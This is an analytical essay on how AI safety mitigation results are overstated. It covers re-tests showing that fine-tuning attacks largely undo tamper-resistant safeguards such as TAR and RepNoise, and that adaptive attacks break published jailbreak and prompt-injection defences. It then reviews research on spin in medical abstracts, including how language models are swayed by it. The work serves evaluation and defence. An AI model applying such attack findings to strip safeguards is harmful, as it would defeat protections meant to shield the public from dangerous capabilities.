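Most results described as unlearning don't compare the model with one retrained without the data. They show that a model fails to give certain answers, but a lower score doesn't always mean the model is closer to real forgetting. A retrained model might still get some answers partly right by reasoning from what it knows, so a model that refuses everything can score lower than one that never saw the data. WMDP doesn't specify a set F of data to forget, so Yoon, Jun and No describe it as a measure of suppressed capability. TOFU includes a retrained model, but they point out that several later papers used TOFU without it.

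They seem right about the word "unlearning", but retraining is a poor standard for safety claims. A model retrained without a set of virology papers might work out the dangerous answers from the other biology it learned, and it would still count as having perfectly unlearned those papers. For dangerous knowledge, we mostly care whether someone can get it out of the model. "Suppression" is a more accurate word for most of the published results, and suppression can still be useful if users can't alter the model.

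### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can train the model further. A small amount of this further training, called fine-tuning, undoes ordinary refusal training. Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

The boldest claim came from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024), which introduced TAR. This method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they make little progress. According to the abstract, adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", where a step is one update of the weights. The tests included 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions without protection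 and 24.0% with TAR. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for a model protected with RMU. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated exam subjects from 67% to 55%.

In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced that they had found contamination in one of their training datasets. They released a corrected model and asked other researchers to use it for evaluations. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports its main results on the corrected model.

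The re-test used the original code for three of the original attacks and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine the random parts of a training run. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks recovered nothing and that the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. In the re-test, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

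All the published figures fell within the range of the five new runs, so the problem was not miscounting. But the abstract made a claim about what adversaries cannot do, and whether that claim is true depends on their best attempt, not their average one. The original paper had reported one attack that largely broke the safeguard, but as Qi and colleagues point out, its security claims didn't emphasise this.

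A later version of the TAR paper, which thanks several of the re-testers for discussions, averages over repeated runs of 26 attacks. It reports a biology score of 35.2% after tampering, a bit higher than before. The objection still applies because this score is also an average.

Qi and colleagues also re-tested RepNoise, a 2024 safeguard meant to stop fine-tuning from making a model answer harmful questions. The developers' code had switched off a source of randomness, so every run came out the same. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result with the randomness off. When they switched it back on, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the unprotected model in two of the three settings they tried.

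The word "unlearning" is also misleading here. TAR and RepNoise are supposed to remove harmful information, but the re-testers could restore the models' abilities without teaching them that information again, so much of it must still have been there. Even without tampering, the first TAR model's score on the biology questions rose from about 25% in the standard format to above 45% when the re-testers asked and scored the same questions differently. The corrected model did not have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

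*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test, with 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, it searched through 40 attack settings. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10%, since a badly damaged model is less useful to an attacker. It rated harm from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its responses were. Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74.

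Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, and Hossain and colleagues used the developers' released weights for these. The undefended model had a worst-case harm score of 0.88. The CRL defence lowered this only to 0.87. TAR lowered it more, by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on the general exam before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of that loss came from not following the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

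The study rebuilt seven defences with the developers' default settings and applied each to three models. With four of the seven, the average harm score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both models for which the study makes this comparison. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

That modest effect is roughly what the TAR developers had claimed for refusals. In their tests, attacks on refusal training after tampering succeeded 72.5% of the time without TAR and 63.9% with it. The two studies measure harm differently, so only the direction of the effect is comparable, but the modest claim about refusals held up better in the re-test than the bold claim about dangerous knowledge.

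A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, describes a similar gap across the field. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers tested them, the best safeguards lasted only several hundred. TamperBench mostly tested models of up to eight billion parameters, though early tests on two larger models gave similar results. It also left out safeguards that rely on the model lacking knowledge of dangerous material, and these might do better.

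### Which opponent should count

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests most failed more than 90% of the time. Variants of simple, known attacks also regularly broke defences for image classifiers that had been published at top conferences.

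A developer could reasonably object that the re-testers changed the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with a lot of computing power because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power is needed to break it. It argues that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in 24 hours.

This seems too strict as a general rule, because making an attack harder does stop people. Qi and colleagues give the example of home safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to buyers, who don't take it to mean that the safe can't be opened. A mitigation paper could make the same sort of claim if it stated the attacker and budget and reported a test that matched them.

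Whether a re-test is fair depends on what the original paper claimed. The TAR re-test was fair by this standard because it used only fine-tuning attacks, as the developers had, and ran them for 1,000 steps when the original claim covered up to 5,000. Existing attacks were also enough for Jia and colleagues to break several prompt-injection defences, including one that OpenAI had deployed in GPT-4o mini.

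TamperBench is a harder case because, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, several of the seven defences it tested were designed for weaker attackers. They therefore also tested two of the defences against a restricted attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After they tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, its harm score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. They searched again for the best restricted attack after the tuning, so the lower scores don't just reflect tuning against one fixed attack. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82.

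Booster could therefore help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where it can limit the training and screen the data. It would do little for a model that anyone can download, so the claim that "Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning" is true only in the first setting.

How well RMU held up also depended on the type of attack. On Llama-3-8B, it resisted attackers who could only ask the model questions. Their best attempt to recover the unlearned knowledge left the biology score at 28%. When Tamirisa and colleagues used RMU as a comparison for TAR, fine-tuning attacks raised the score to an average of 57.7%. The two groups set up RMU separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

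Fine-tuning attacks may be too narrow a test of safeguards on open-weight models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves can tamper with it without changing its weights, and that this takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. If so, a safeguard that withstands every fine-tuning attack could still fail to prevent misuse.

### Why there is no failure rate

We can't estimate what share of all published mitigations fail from the failure rate in these studies, because the mitigations they tested weren't chosen at random.

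Re-testers don't seem to have picked easy targets. Qi and colleagues chose TAR and RepNoise because both papers clearly stated what attacker they assumed and what would count as failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* selected defences to cover a wide range of techniques, and Lizzo and Heck used the best method they had. Clearly specified papers with released models are probably better than average. Claims in a vague paper with no released model are much harder to refute, and may survive because nobody can test them properly.

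Methods usually attract re-testers because their reported results were impressive, which makes a decline on re-test more likely. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each developer's measurement includes some luck. The method with the best published score will get the most attention, and it will probably score lower the second time even if everyone tests honestly. Choosing methods for their high scores therefore explains some of the decline, but it can't easily explain a fall from near-perfect protection to almost none.

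Published re-tests may overstate how often mitigations fail, because breaking a famous defence makes a better paper than finding that a defence works about as well as its developers said. Suppose researchers re-test 100 mitigations and 40 fail. If they publish 90% of the failures and 20% of the successes, readers will see 36 failures and 12 successes, an apparent failure rate of 75%. I don't know the real publication rates, and I haven't seen anyone measure them for AI safety. Studies that test many methods at once are less prone to this bias because they can report the successes alongside the failures, as Diamant and colleagues did with RMU.

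The studies also overlap. TAR appears in both fine-tuning re-tests, and NPO appears in all three unlearning studies. Many of the experiments use Llama-3-8B or a close relative. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-authored both the TAR re-test and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Six studies with shared methods, models and authors provide less evidence about the whole literature than six unrelated ones would, though the overlap doesn't make their results wrong.

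Even with a random sample, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a failure. RMU's biology score on Zephyr rose only from 32% to 36% under attack, which most people would call a success if the model hadn't also lost half its score on harmless biology questions. TAR lowered the harm score by 0.12, but the resulting model did badly on a general exam. Booster works against one attacker but not another. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to fix the attacker, the acceptable loss of usefulness and the threshold for failure before testing, then draw mitigations at random from a defined list and publish every result. None of these studies was designed that way, and re-tests of any kind are still rare.

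## How abstracts overstate results and what that does to readers

The abstract of the paper that introduced TAR stated that adversaries could not remove the safeguard, but the paper also reported an attack that largely broke it. Readers who stop at the abstract, as many do, would miss the attack. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians were 2.4 times as likely to read the abstract as the whole paper.

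Medical researchers have counted how often abstracts overstate results, and have run randomised experiments to see whether readers believe them. AI researchers have only begun to count, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment on readers of AI safety papers.

### How researchers code spin

Coding a paper for spin means comparing its claims with its findings, using a fixed list of ways the two can differ. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) started from 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006. The researchers kept the 72 that had a clear primary outcome and found no statistically significant difference in it (p ≥ 0.05), meaning that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least as big as the observed one would occur at least 5% of the time. Two readers assessed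 each article with a form they had tested beforehand.

Using only these trials makes spin much easier to spot. They didn't show what they were designed to show, so an abstract that recommends the treatment must be relying on something else. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) reuses the classification and lists the usual substitutes. Authors may emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients. They may report that the treated patients improved over time, which proves little because many patients improve anyway. Or they may treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.

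The 2010 study found these rates of spin in the 72 reports:

| Part of the report | Share with spin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 10% to 29% |
| Abstract, results | 38% | 26% to 50% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% | 46% to 70% |
| Main text, results | 29% | 19% to 41% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% | 31% to 55% |
| Main text, conclusions | 50% | 38% to 62% |

Reading the paper's own conclusions instead of the abstract's doesn't help much, since half of those had spin too. The results section of the main text is better, although almost a third of the reports had spin there as well.

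Yun and colleagues reprint a breast cancer trial, with the drug names masked, that shows what coders look for. The disease progressed 8% slower with the new treatment than with the old one (hazard ratio 0.92), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14. The abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one and gave patients another option. The claim about effectiveness goes too far, because the interval includes the possibility that the disease progresses 14% faster with the new treatment.

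Researchers rewrote this abstract to remove the spin, and their version concludes that the treatment "was not more effective". This is arguably too negative. The interval also includes 26% slower progression, so the trial failed to show a benefit but didn't rule one out. Experiments on readers use pairs of abstracts like this one, so overly negative rewrites may account for part of the difference they find.

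### Why the rates vary so widely

*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review by Chiu and colleagues, covered 35 reports on spin, 31 of which measured how common it was. Across 13 measurements in trial abstracts, the median rate of spin was 57%, and the rates ranged from 10% to 84%. In main texts, they ranged from 19% to 100%.

Some of this range comes from the choice of studies. When Chiu and colleagues looked only at trials that were designed to show one treatment was better but had nonsignificant primary outcomes, the rates in abstracts were between 40% and 68%. Authors have less reason to distract readers from their main result when it is positive.

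The rate of spin also differs between fields, even among trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which covered the field's five highest-impact journals, found spin in about a third of abstracts. The rate was 57% in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, 63% in *"Spin" in wound care research* and 78% in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*. Each study covered between 27 and 93 abstracts, so chance accounts for some of the spread. The confidence interval for the cardiovascular rate is 47% to 67%.

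Definitions probably matter more. Veldhuis, Nuijts and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration*, looked for persuasive language in 96 trials of treatments for an eye disease. They found it in 64% of abstracts and 94% of main texts. But they counted as persuasive any favourable result described as "significant" without a p-value or confidence interval, and this was the most common kind in abstracts. An author could do that out of carelessness or to save space. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* defined persuasive language differently and found it in only 26% of abstracts.

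That study found at least one kind of spin in 84% of the 128 abstracts it examined. The most common kind, in 53%, was causal language, such as writing that a treatment "improves" survival when the researchers hadn't randomly assigned patients to treatments. The same sentence could be fair in a randomised trial. Spin takes different forms in different types of study, so a coding scheme written for one type will miss some spin in another.

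Coders also disagree. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Yavchitz and colleagues had an average kappa of 0.56 for spin, which is moderate, and settled the differences by discussion. Of the 34 reports in Chiu's review that assessed documents for spin, only two hid details such as the authors, funder or journal from the coders. A coder who already distrusts drug companies might find more spin in their trials. The review couldn't establish whether industry funding is associated with more spin.

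### What spin does to human readers

A biased sentence does little harm if readers see through it. The best-known test of whether they do is SPIIN, a randomised trial with 300 clinicians, which Boutron and colleagues published in 2014. The researchers took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that had nonsignificant primary outcomes and spun conclusions. They wrote a version of each without spin, kept it within 25 words of the original's length, and masked the treatment names in both. Each clinician read one abstract and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

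The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives average scores of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The readers were experts who ran trials, wrote them up or reviewed grants, and on average they doubted the treatment even when the abstract was spun. They also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, yet were more interested in reading the full article. So they seem to have noticed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

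Clinicians with less research experience may be easier to sway. *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial* tested 128 physiotherapists in India and found a difference of 1.8 points (6.1 with spin, 4.3 without). Khanpara and Prakash (2021), who ran the trial, write in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* that most participants who read the original abstract didn't notice the spin. But the trial used only one abstract, which they chose for its high level of spin, so a typical abstract could have a much smaller effect.

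Patients usually read about research in the news. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, ran three trials with 300 participants each, nearly all of them patients. Each trial used ten news stories about one type of study. The participants rated how likely the treatment was to help patients:

| Type of study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
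|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are two to three times the size of the one in SPIIN. Boutron and colleagues suggest this is because news stories contain more spin than abstracts and fewer figures that would let a reader correct for it, and because trial researchers are better at interpreting research. The design of the news trials probably contributed too. When several stories about a study had spin, the team chose the one with the most. They also added warnings to the versions without spin, so the trials measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding caution.

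According to one of the suggested warnings, fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for use in patients. Removing the spin lowered readers' expectations, but they remained far too high. Readers of the versions without spin gave treatments at this stage an average of 5.8 out of 10.

The sample was also unusual. The researchers emailed about 81,000 members of an online patient community to get 900 responses, and more than 80% of participants were women. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two versions fair, but people who volunteer for a survey about health news may react differently from other patients.

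A trial in Japan randomised 622 primary care doctors to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion, and found no effect on how beneficial they thought the treatment was. The difference was 0.07 points on the same 0 to 10 scale, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) explains that when an abstract failed to report the primary outcome result properly, the researchers added it so that a careful reader could check the conclusion against the data. In SPIIN, omitting or only partly reporting that result counted as a kind of spin, and readers of the spun versions often had no such result to check.

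The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a true effect of 0.3 points would fit inside both intervals. But the Japanese doctors also rated the overstated conclusions as less valid, by 0.97 points, so many of them noticed the mismatch. The simplest explanation is that overstated wording misleads readers only a little when the abstract clearly reports the main result, and more when the abstract omits it.

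Not all of the doctors noticed the overstatement. Of the 286 who read an overstated abstract and finished the survey, 127 gave its conclusion a validity score of five or more. Doctors who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of scoring it lower, while each extra ten years in practice cut those odds by a third. But when the conclusion was sound, only half of the doctors who had led research scored it five or more, compared with 60% of the others. Tsujimoto and colleagues conclude that these doctors may be stricter about everything rather than better at spotting overstatement.

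All of these trials asked people for an opinion about an abstract or a news story, and none followed what they did next. A difference of one or two points on a rating scale might change which drug a doctor prescribes, or it might disappear once the doctor reads a guideline or talks to a colleague.

It is also hard to get authors to remove spin. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* summarises a 2021 randomised trial in which an editorial intervention aimed at abstract conclusions had no significant effect. The Japanese result suggests that editors could ask authors to include the main result in the abstract, however they word the conclusion. This is a more modest request and would be easier to check.

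### From the abstract to the news

Yavchitz and colleagues studied how spin passes from papers to the public. They compared each of 70 press releases about randomised trials, issued over four months in 2009 and 2010, with the paper's abstract and, where they could find one, a news story.

Of the 28 papers with spin in the abstract's conclusions, 26 (93%) had a press release with spin, compared with 7 (17%) of the 42 papers without spin in those conclusions. The first group was therefore 5.6 times as likely to have a release with spin (risk ratio interval 2.8 to 11.0). After the researchers adjusted for journal type and trial size, spin in the abstract was the only factor that still predicted spin in the release. Releases written by press officers had spin about as often as the others (48% and 47%).

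For 41 of the trials, they also found news coverage. Seventeen of these trials had spin in the abstract, and in 16 of them the same spin appeared in the press release and then in the news. Journalists seem to have passed on much more spin than they added, since 19 of the 41 press releases had spin, compared with 21 of the news stories.

This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the abstract caused the later overstatements. A researcher who overstates a result in the abstract may well do the same when talking to the press office. Even so, the same claims reappeared at each stage, so a more accurate abstract would probably have improved at least some of the coverage.

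The researchers also had separate pairs of assessors judge each treatment from the full article or from the press release alone. Those who read the articles judged 54% of the treatments beneficial and 26% neutral. Those who read the press releases judged 79% beneficial and 3% neutral. Most of the inconclusive results looked beneficial in the press releases. Only 14% of the press releases mentioned any limitation of the study.

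Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, found spin in 88% of 130 stories from the health section of Google News, compared with about half of the stories in the earlier study. The difference doesn't show that journalism got worse, because the 2015 study included animal studies and studies without randomisation, which offer more chances to overstate, and counted hype words such as "breakthrough" as spin. Haneef and colleagues didn't check the original papers for spin, so they couldn't tell where it came from. Most readers couldn't easily check either, because 78% of the stories gave no full reference or link to the paper.

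### Language models as readers

People increasingly ask language models to read papers for them. Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 models and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised every model's ratings more than it had raised the clinicians'. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians.

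Many of these models could recognise spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models that were good at detecting spin were more easily swayed by it than the clinicians were. A model that can detect spin when asked doesn't necessarily check for it before judging a treatment.

The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in simple language for the public. Three models then rated the treatments based on these summaries, and scored them 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No human readers rated the summaries, so it isn't clear how much they would mislead a patient.

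Calling the models gullible is only partly fair, because the two versions of an abstract contain different evidence. In one pair, the spun version reported a significant improvement in a subgroup of women with mildly abnormal test results. The rewritten version left this out and gave the nonsignificant result for all the women. A reader who trusts the figures in each version should give the spun one a higher score. The clinicians, unlike the models, seem to have been suspicious about why an abstract would report only that subgroup.

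Prompting can supply some of that suspicion. When Yun and colleagues told the models whether each abstract contained spin, the gap fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points. Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced it further, to 1.14. They later tried 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The gap there started at 1.99 points. Telling the models which abstracts had spin cut it to 1.05, but giving them their own earlier judgments about spin did not reduce it.

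The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and no published study seems to have repeated the tests with current models. Newer systems are much better at detection. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), for example, an AI auditor caught every claim that the researchers had deliberately widened beyond its evidence. But better detection may not be enough, since models that were good at detection in the older tests were swayed too.

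*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as reviewers of paragraphs that other AI models had rewritten from computer science papers. Removing only the unsupported qualifications from the paragraphs lowered the overall scores by 0.82 points out of ten, and the reviews complained of broad claims. Marking down bold writing in a review doesn't show that these models would resist spin when asked whether a treatment works. The clinicians in SPIIN also marked spun trials down for rigour, yet they believed in the treatment more.

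### What researchers have measured in AI papers

The largest count of overgeneral claims in AI research comes from Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*. They collected 18,574 papers that test language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used an AI model to classify whether each paper's title and abstract drew a conclusion about the models tested or about AI in general. After a statistical correction, they estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, with an interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% a year.

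Researchers often tested models much weaker than the best available. The gap between the median paper's best model and the strongest public model at the time was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18% of papers with available full text gave test dates, so readers often can't tell what state AI was in at the time.

A general conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models, and they point out that a result from an old model may still hold. Their main example is an abstract that concludes language models fail at clinical diagnosis after a test of one small model, which would make AI look worse than it is. A mitigation paper that claims to protect "language models" after testing one small model would instead make its method look better than it is. When re-tested, for example, TAR lowered the average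 harm score on only one of three models.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) asked whether abstracts state their results more strongly than the rest of the paper. He used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to score how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result, from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, including one on electronics, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little.

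This fits the 2010 trial study, which found less spin in discussions than in the conclusions of abstracts. But Thelwall measured how strongly claims were worded, and a strongly worded claim can be correct. Authors normally put their caveats in the discussion, so the discussion would score lower even in a paper whose abstract was accurate. Thelwall also used only one model and didn't have people check its scores, reasoning that the aim was to learn how an AI model would read the papers.

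Comparing each abstract with its own paper measures overstatement more directly. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* did this for 87 medical trials and found that 13% had a stronger conclusion in the abstract than in the full text. Sometimes the abstract is more careful than the rest of the paper. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the safety case's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm, while a diagram inside said it "could not".

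Neither *Frontier Lag* nor Thelwall's study measures spin in mitigation papers, and no other published study appears to. Gringras and Salahshoor name a 2024 audit of "safetywashing" as the study closest to their own in method. The audit compares claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them, but at the level of benchmarks.

Liao and colleagues come nearer in one respect, because they checked claims from computer science papers against the full text. Two PhD students judged 58 claims, most of which GPT-6 Astra had retracted when asked to revise the paragraphs to address reviewers' likely concerns. Among the claims the model had changed, the students agreed that 20 were overstated or contradicted by the paper's own results, 4 were supported, and 15 were interpretations the results couldn't settle. These counts can't be used to estimate how common overstatement is, because most of the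 sample was claims the model had retracted. But the students' kappa was between 0.68 and 0.83, which shows that people can make these judgements fairly consistently.

The same project suggests that the count may be hard to automate. The researchers had an AI judge label 482 claims using only a summary of each paper's methods and results. When two other students checked a sample, they agreed with none of the judge's 12 "overstated" labels. The researchers dropped the judge's labels from their conclusions.

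### How to code a mitigation paper

Mitigation papers rarely have a registered primary outcome, and their main results are usually statistically significant. For example, a fall in the attack success rate from 40% to 5% on 500 prompts is far larger than chance would produce. The medical coding scheme therefore needs a different starting point for these papers.

Coders in medicine have also had to deal with missing primary outcomes. *"Spin" in wound care research* included trials that never clearly specified one. For most of the dentistry trials, the coders treated the outcome used to calculate the sample size as the primary one. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* is closer to AI safety. Its reviewers had no registrations or protocols, so they checked whether each paper's results matched its methods section.

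Before reading the abstract, the coder of a mitigation paper could read the introduction and methods and write down what harm the method is meant to prevent, which attackers it is meant to stop and which models it is for. The main outcome would then be the success rate of the strongest attack in the paper that such an attacker could carry out, together with the loss of usefulness. This rule can't show whether the authors left out other tests they ran, as registration might, but it stops them from choosing the most flattering result as the main one.

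Haneef and colleagues sort spin into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and misleading extrapolation. Most of the specific kinds have a counterpart in mitigation papers:

| Spin in medical papers | Counterpart in mitigation papers |
|---|---|
| Reporting only the favourable outcomes | Giving the success rate of a static test and leaving out a worse result from an adaptive test |
| Leaving out side effects | Leaving out refusals of harmless requests or lower scores on ordinary tasks |
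| Treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of equivalence | Claiming that usefulness is "preserved" because a small test found no clear loss |
| Claiming cause and effect without randomisation | Claiming that a method "removes" knowledge when the tests show only that the model stopped giving it in answers |
| Applying animal results to humans | Applying results from one small model to language models in general |
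| Using hype words | Calling a defence "robust" or "tamper-proof" without naming the attacks it resisted |

Reporting each kind of spin separately would be better than giving one figure for papers with "any spin". Nearly every mitigation paper would probably be counted under a definition as broad as the one for the eye disease trials, and the figure wouldn't distinguish a missing confidence interval from a missing attack.

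Suppose researchers test a new kind of refusal training on one model with eight billion parameters. It cuts the success rate of 500 published jailbreak prompts from 40% to 3%. An appendix describes an adaptive attack on 50 harmful requests, with up to 100 attempts at each. The attack succeeds on 46 requests without the method and on 23 with it. The trained model also refuses 15% of harmless requests, up from 4%. The abstract reads:

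> Our method makes large language models robust to jailbreaks, reducing attack success to 3% while preserving usefulness.

The 3% is correct, but a coder would mark three problems. "Large language models" extrapolates from one model, "robust to jailbreaks" ignores the adaptive attack, and "preserving usefulness" contradicts the figures for harmless requests. An accurate version would be:

> On one 8B model, our method reduced the success rate of 500 published jailbreak prompts from 40% to 3%. An adaptive attack with up to 100 attempts per request still succeeded on 23 of 50 requests, compared with 46 without the method. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 15%.

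The accurate version contains no "may" or "might". Liao and colleagues found that most of the qualifications AI models added to papers told a careful reader nothing new. The four people who read GPT-6 Astra's cautious rewrites also found them harder to follow. "Further work is needed to establish robustness" would also tell a careful reader nothing new here, because the researchers already know how often the adaptive attack works.

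Authors could fairly object that the accurate version is more than twice as long and that conferences limit the length of abstracts. If an abstract has room for only one result, it should be the one from the adaptive attack. A method that halves a determined attacker's success rate is still worth publishing, and readers who see that number are much less likely to be misled by the word "robust".

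## How results travel through preprints and citations into policy

AI researchers often post a mitigation paper as a preprint months before a conference finishes reviewing it, and anyone advising a government can cite it the same day, before reviewers have had a chance to correct its claims. When biomedical researchers compared preprints with the journal versions of the same studies, they found that most conclusions changed little, so knowing that a paper is a preprint doesn't help much in judging whether it overstates its results.

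### What peer review changes

Most of the comparisons date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical researchers began to use preprints on a large scale. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared 184 preprints with the articles that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, compared 547 pairs, starting from everything first posted in September 2020 on medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, had 66 pairs, on treatments and other measures against the disease. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covered 119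 randomised trials. Each group checked whether the main conclusion had changed:

| Study | Pairs | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 | 17.2% of COVID-19 papers, 7.2% of others |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 | 3.8% |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 66 | 29% |
| *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* | 119 | 2% |

Much of the difference between the studies' figures probably comes from what each group counted as a change. Oikonomidi and colleagues counted changes in how certain a conclusion sounded, such as adding a call for more research to a confident conclusion. Janda and colleagues treated two conclusions as the same if they made similar statements about the findings and what these meant for health. Brierley and colleagues recorded small changes separately from the major ones in the table. More than half of the abstracts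 they studied had changes that slightly altered, strengthened or softened a main conclusion, and only one abstract contradicted its earlier version.

The strictest measure is the most useful for spotting overstatement. Oikonomidi and colleagues also compared successive versions of preprints, which brought the total to 40 changed conclusions. The most common change, in 12 of the 40, added uncertainty to a positive conclusion, while six conclusions went from neutral to positive. Revision therefore removed some overconfidence, but the comparison can't show whether reviewers asked for the changes or the authors made them on their own.

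Between preprint and journal publication, a paper's numbers change more often than its conclusion. In Janda and colleagues' sample, the main results were numerically identical in 81% of preprint-article pairs, and in about two-thirds of the rest the effect kept the same direction and statistical significance. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* found only trivial differences in most COVID-19 drug trials, although the direction of the effect changed in one.

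Sometimes results changed between versions because the authors had collected more data. Oikonomidi and colleagues describe a trial whose first preprint covered 44 patients and reported adverse events in 24% of those taking one of the treatments. Three weeks later, a new version covered 86 patients and reported 35%. The first version didn't identify its results as preliminary.

Bero, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of preprints and final journal publications from COVID-19 Studies*, looked for spin in the preprint and journal versions of 67 studies. They found it in 28 preprints (42%) and 25 journal articles (37%). Of the 28 studies with spin in the preprint, 23 still had it in the journal version. Learning that one of these papers was a preprint should therefore have made a reader only slightly more suspicious of it. However, Brierley and colleagues cite a study by Kataoka that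 found a higher rate of spin in the preprints of COVID-19 trials than in the published versions.

These results are only partly reassuring about preprints. Peer review may leave a conclusion unchanged because it was accurate, or because the reviewers missed the problem. The 2010 study that found spin in the conclusions of 58% of abstracts examined published trial reports, so publication had not removed the spin.

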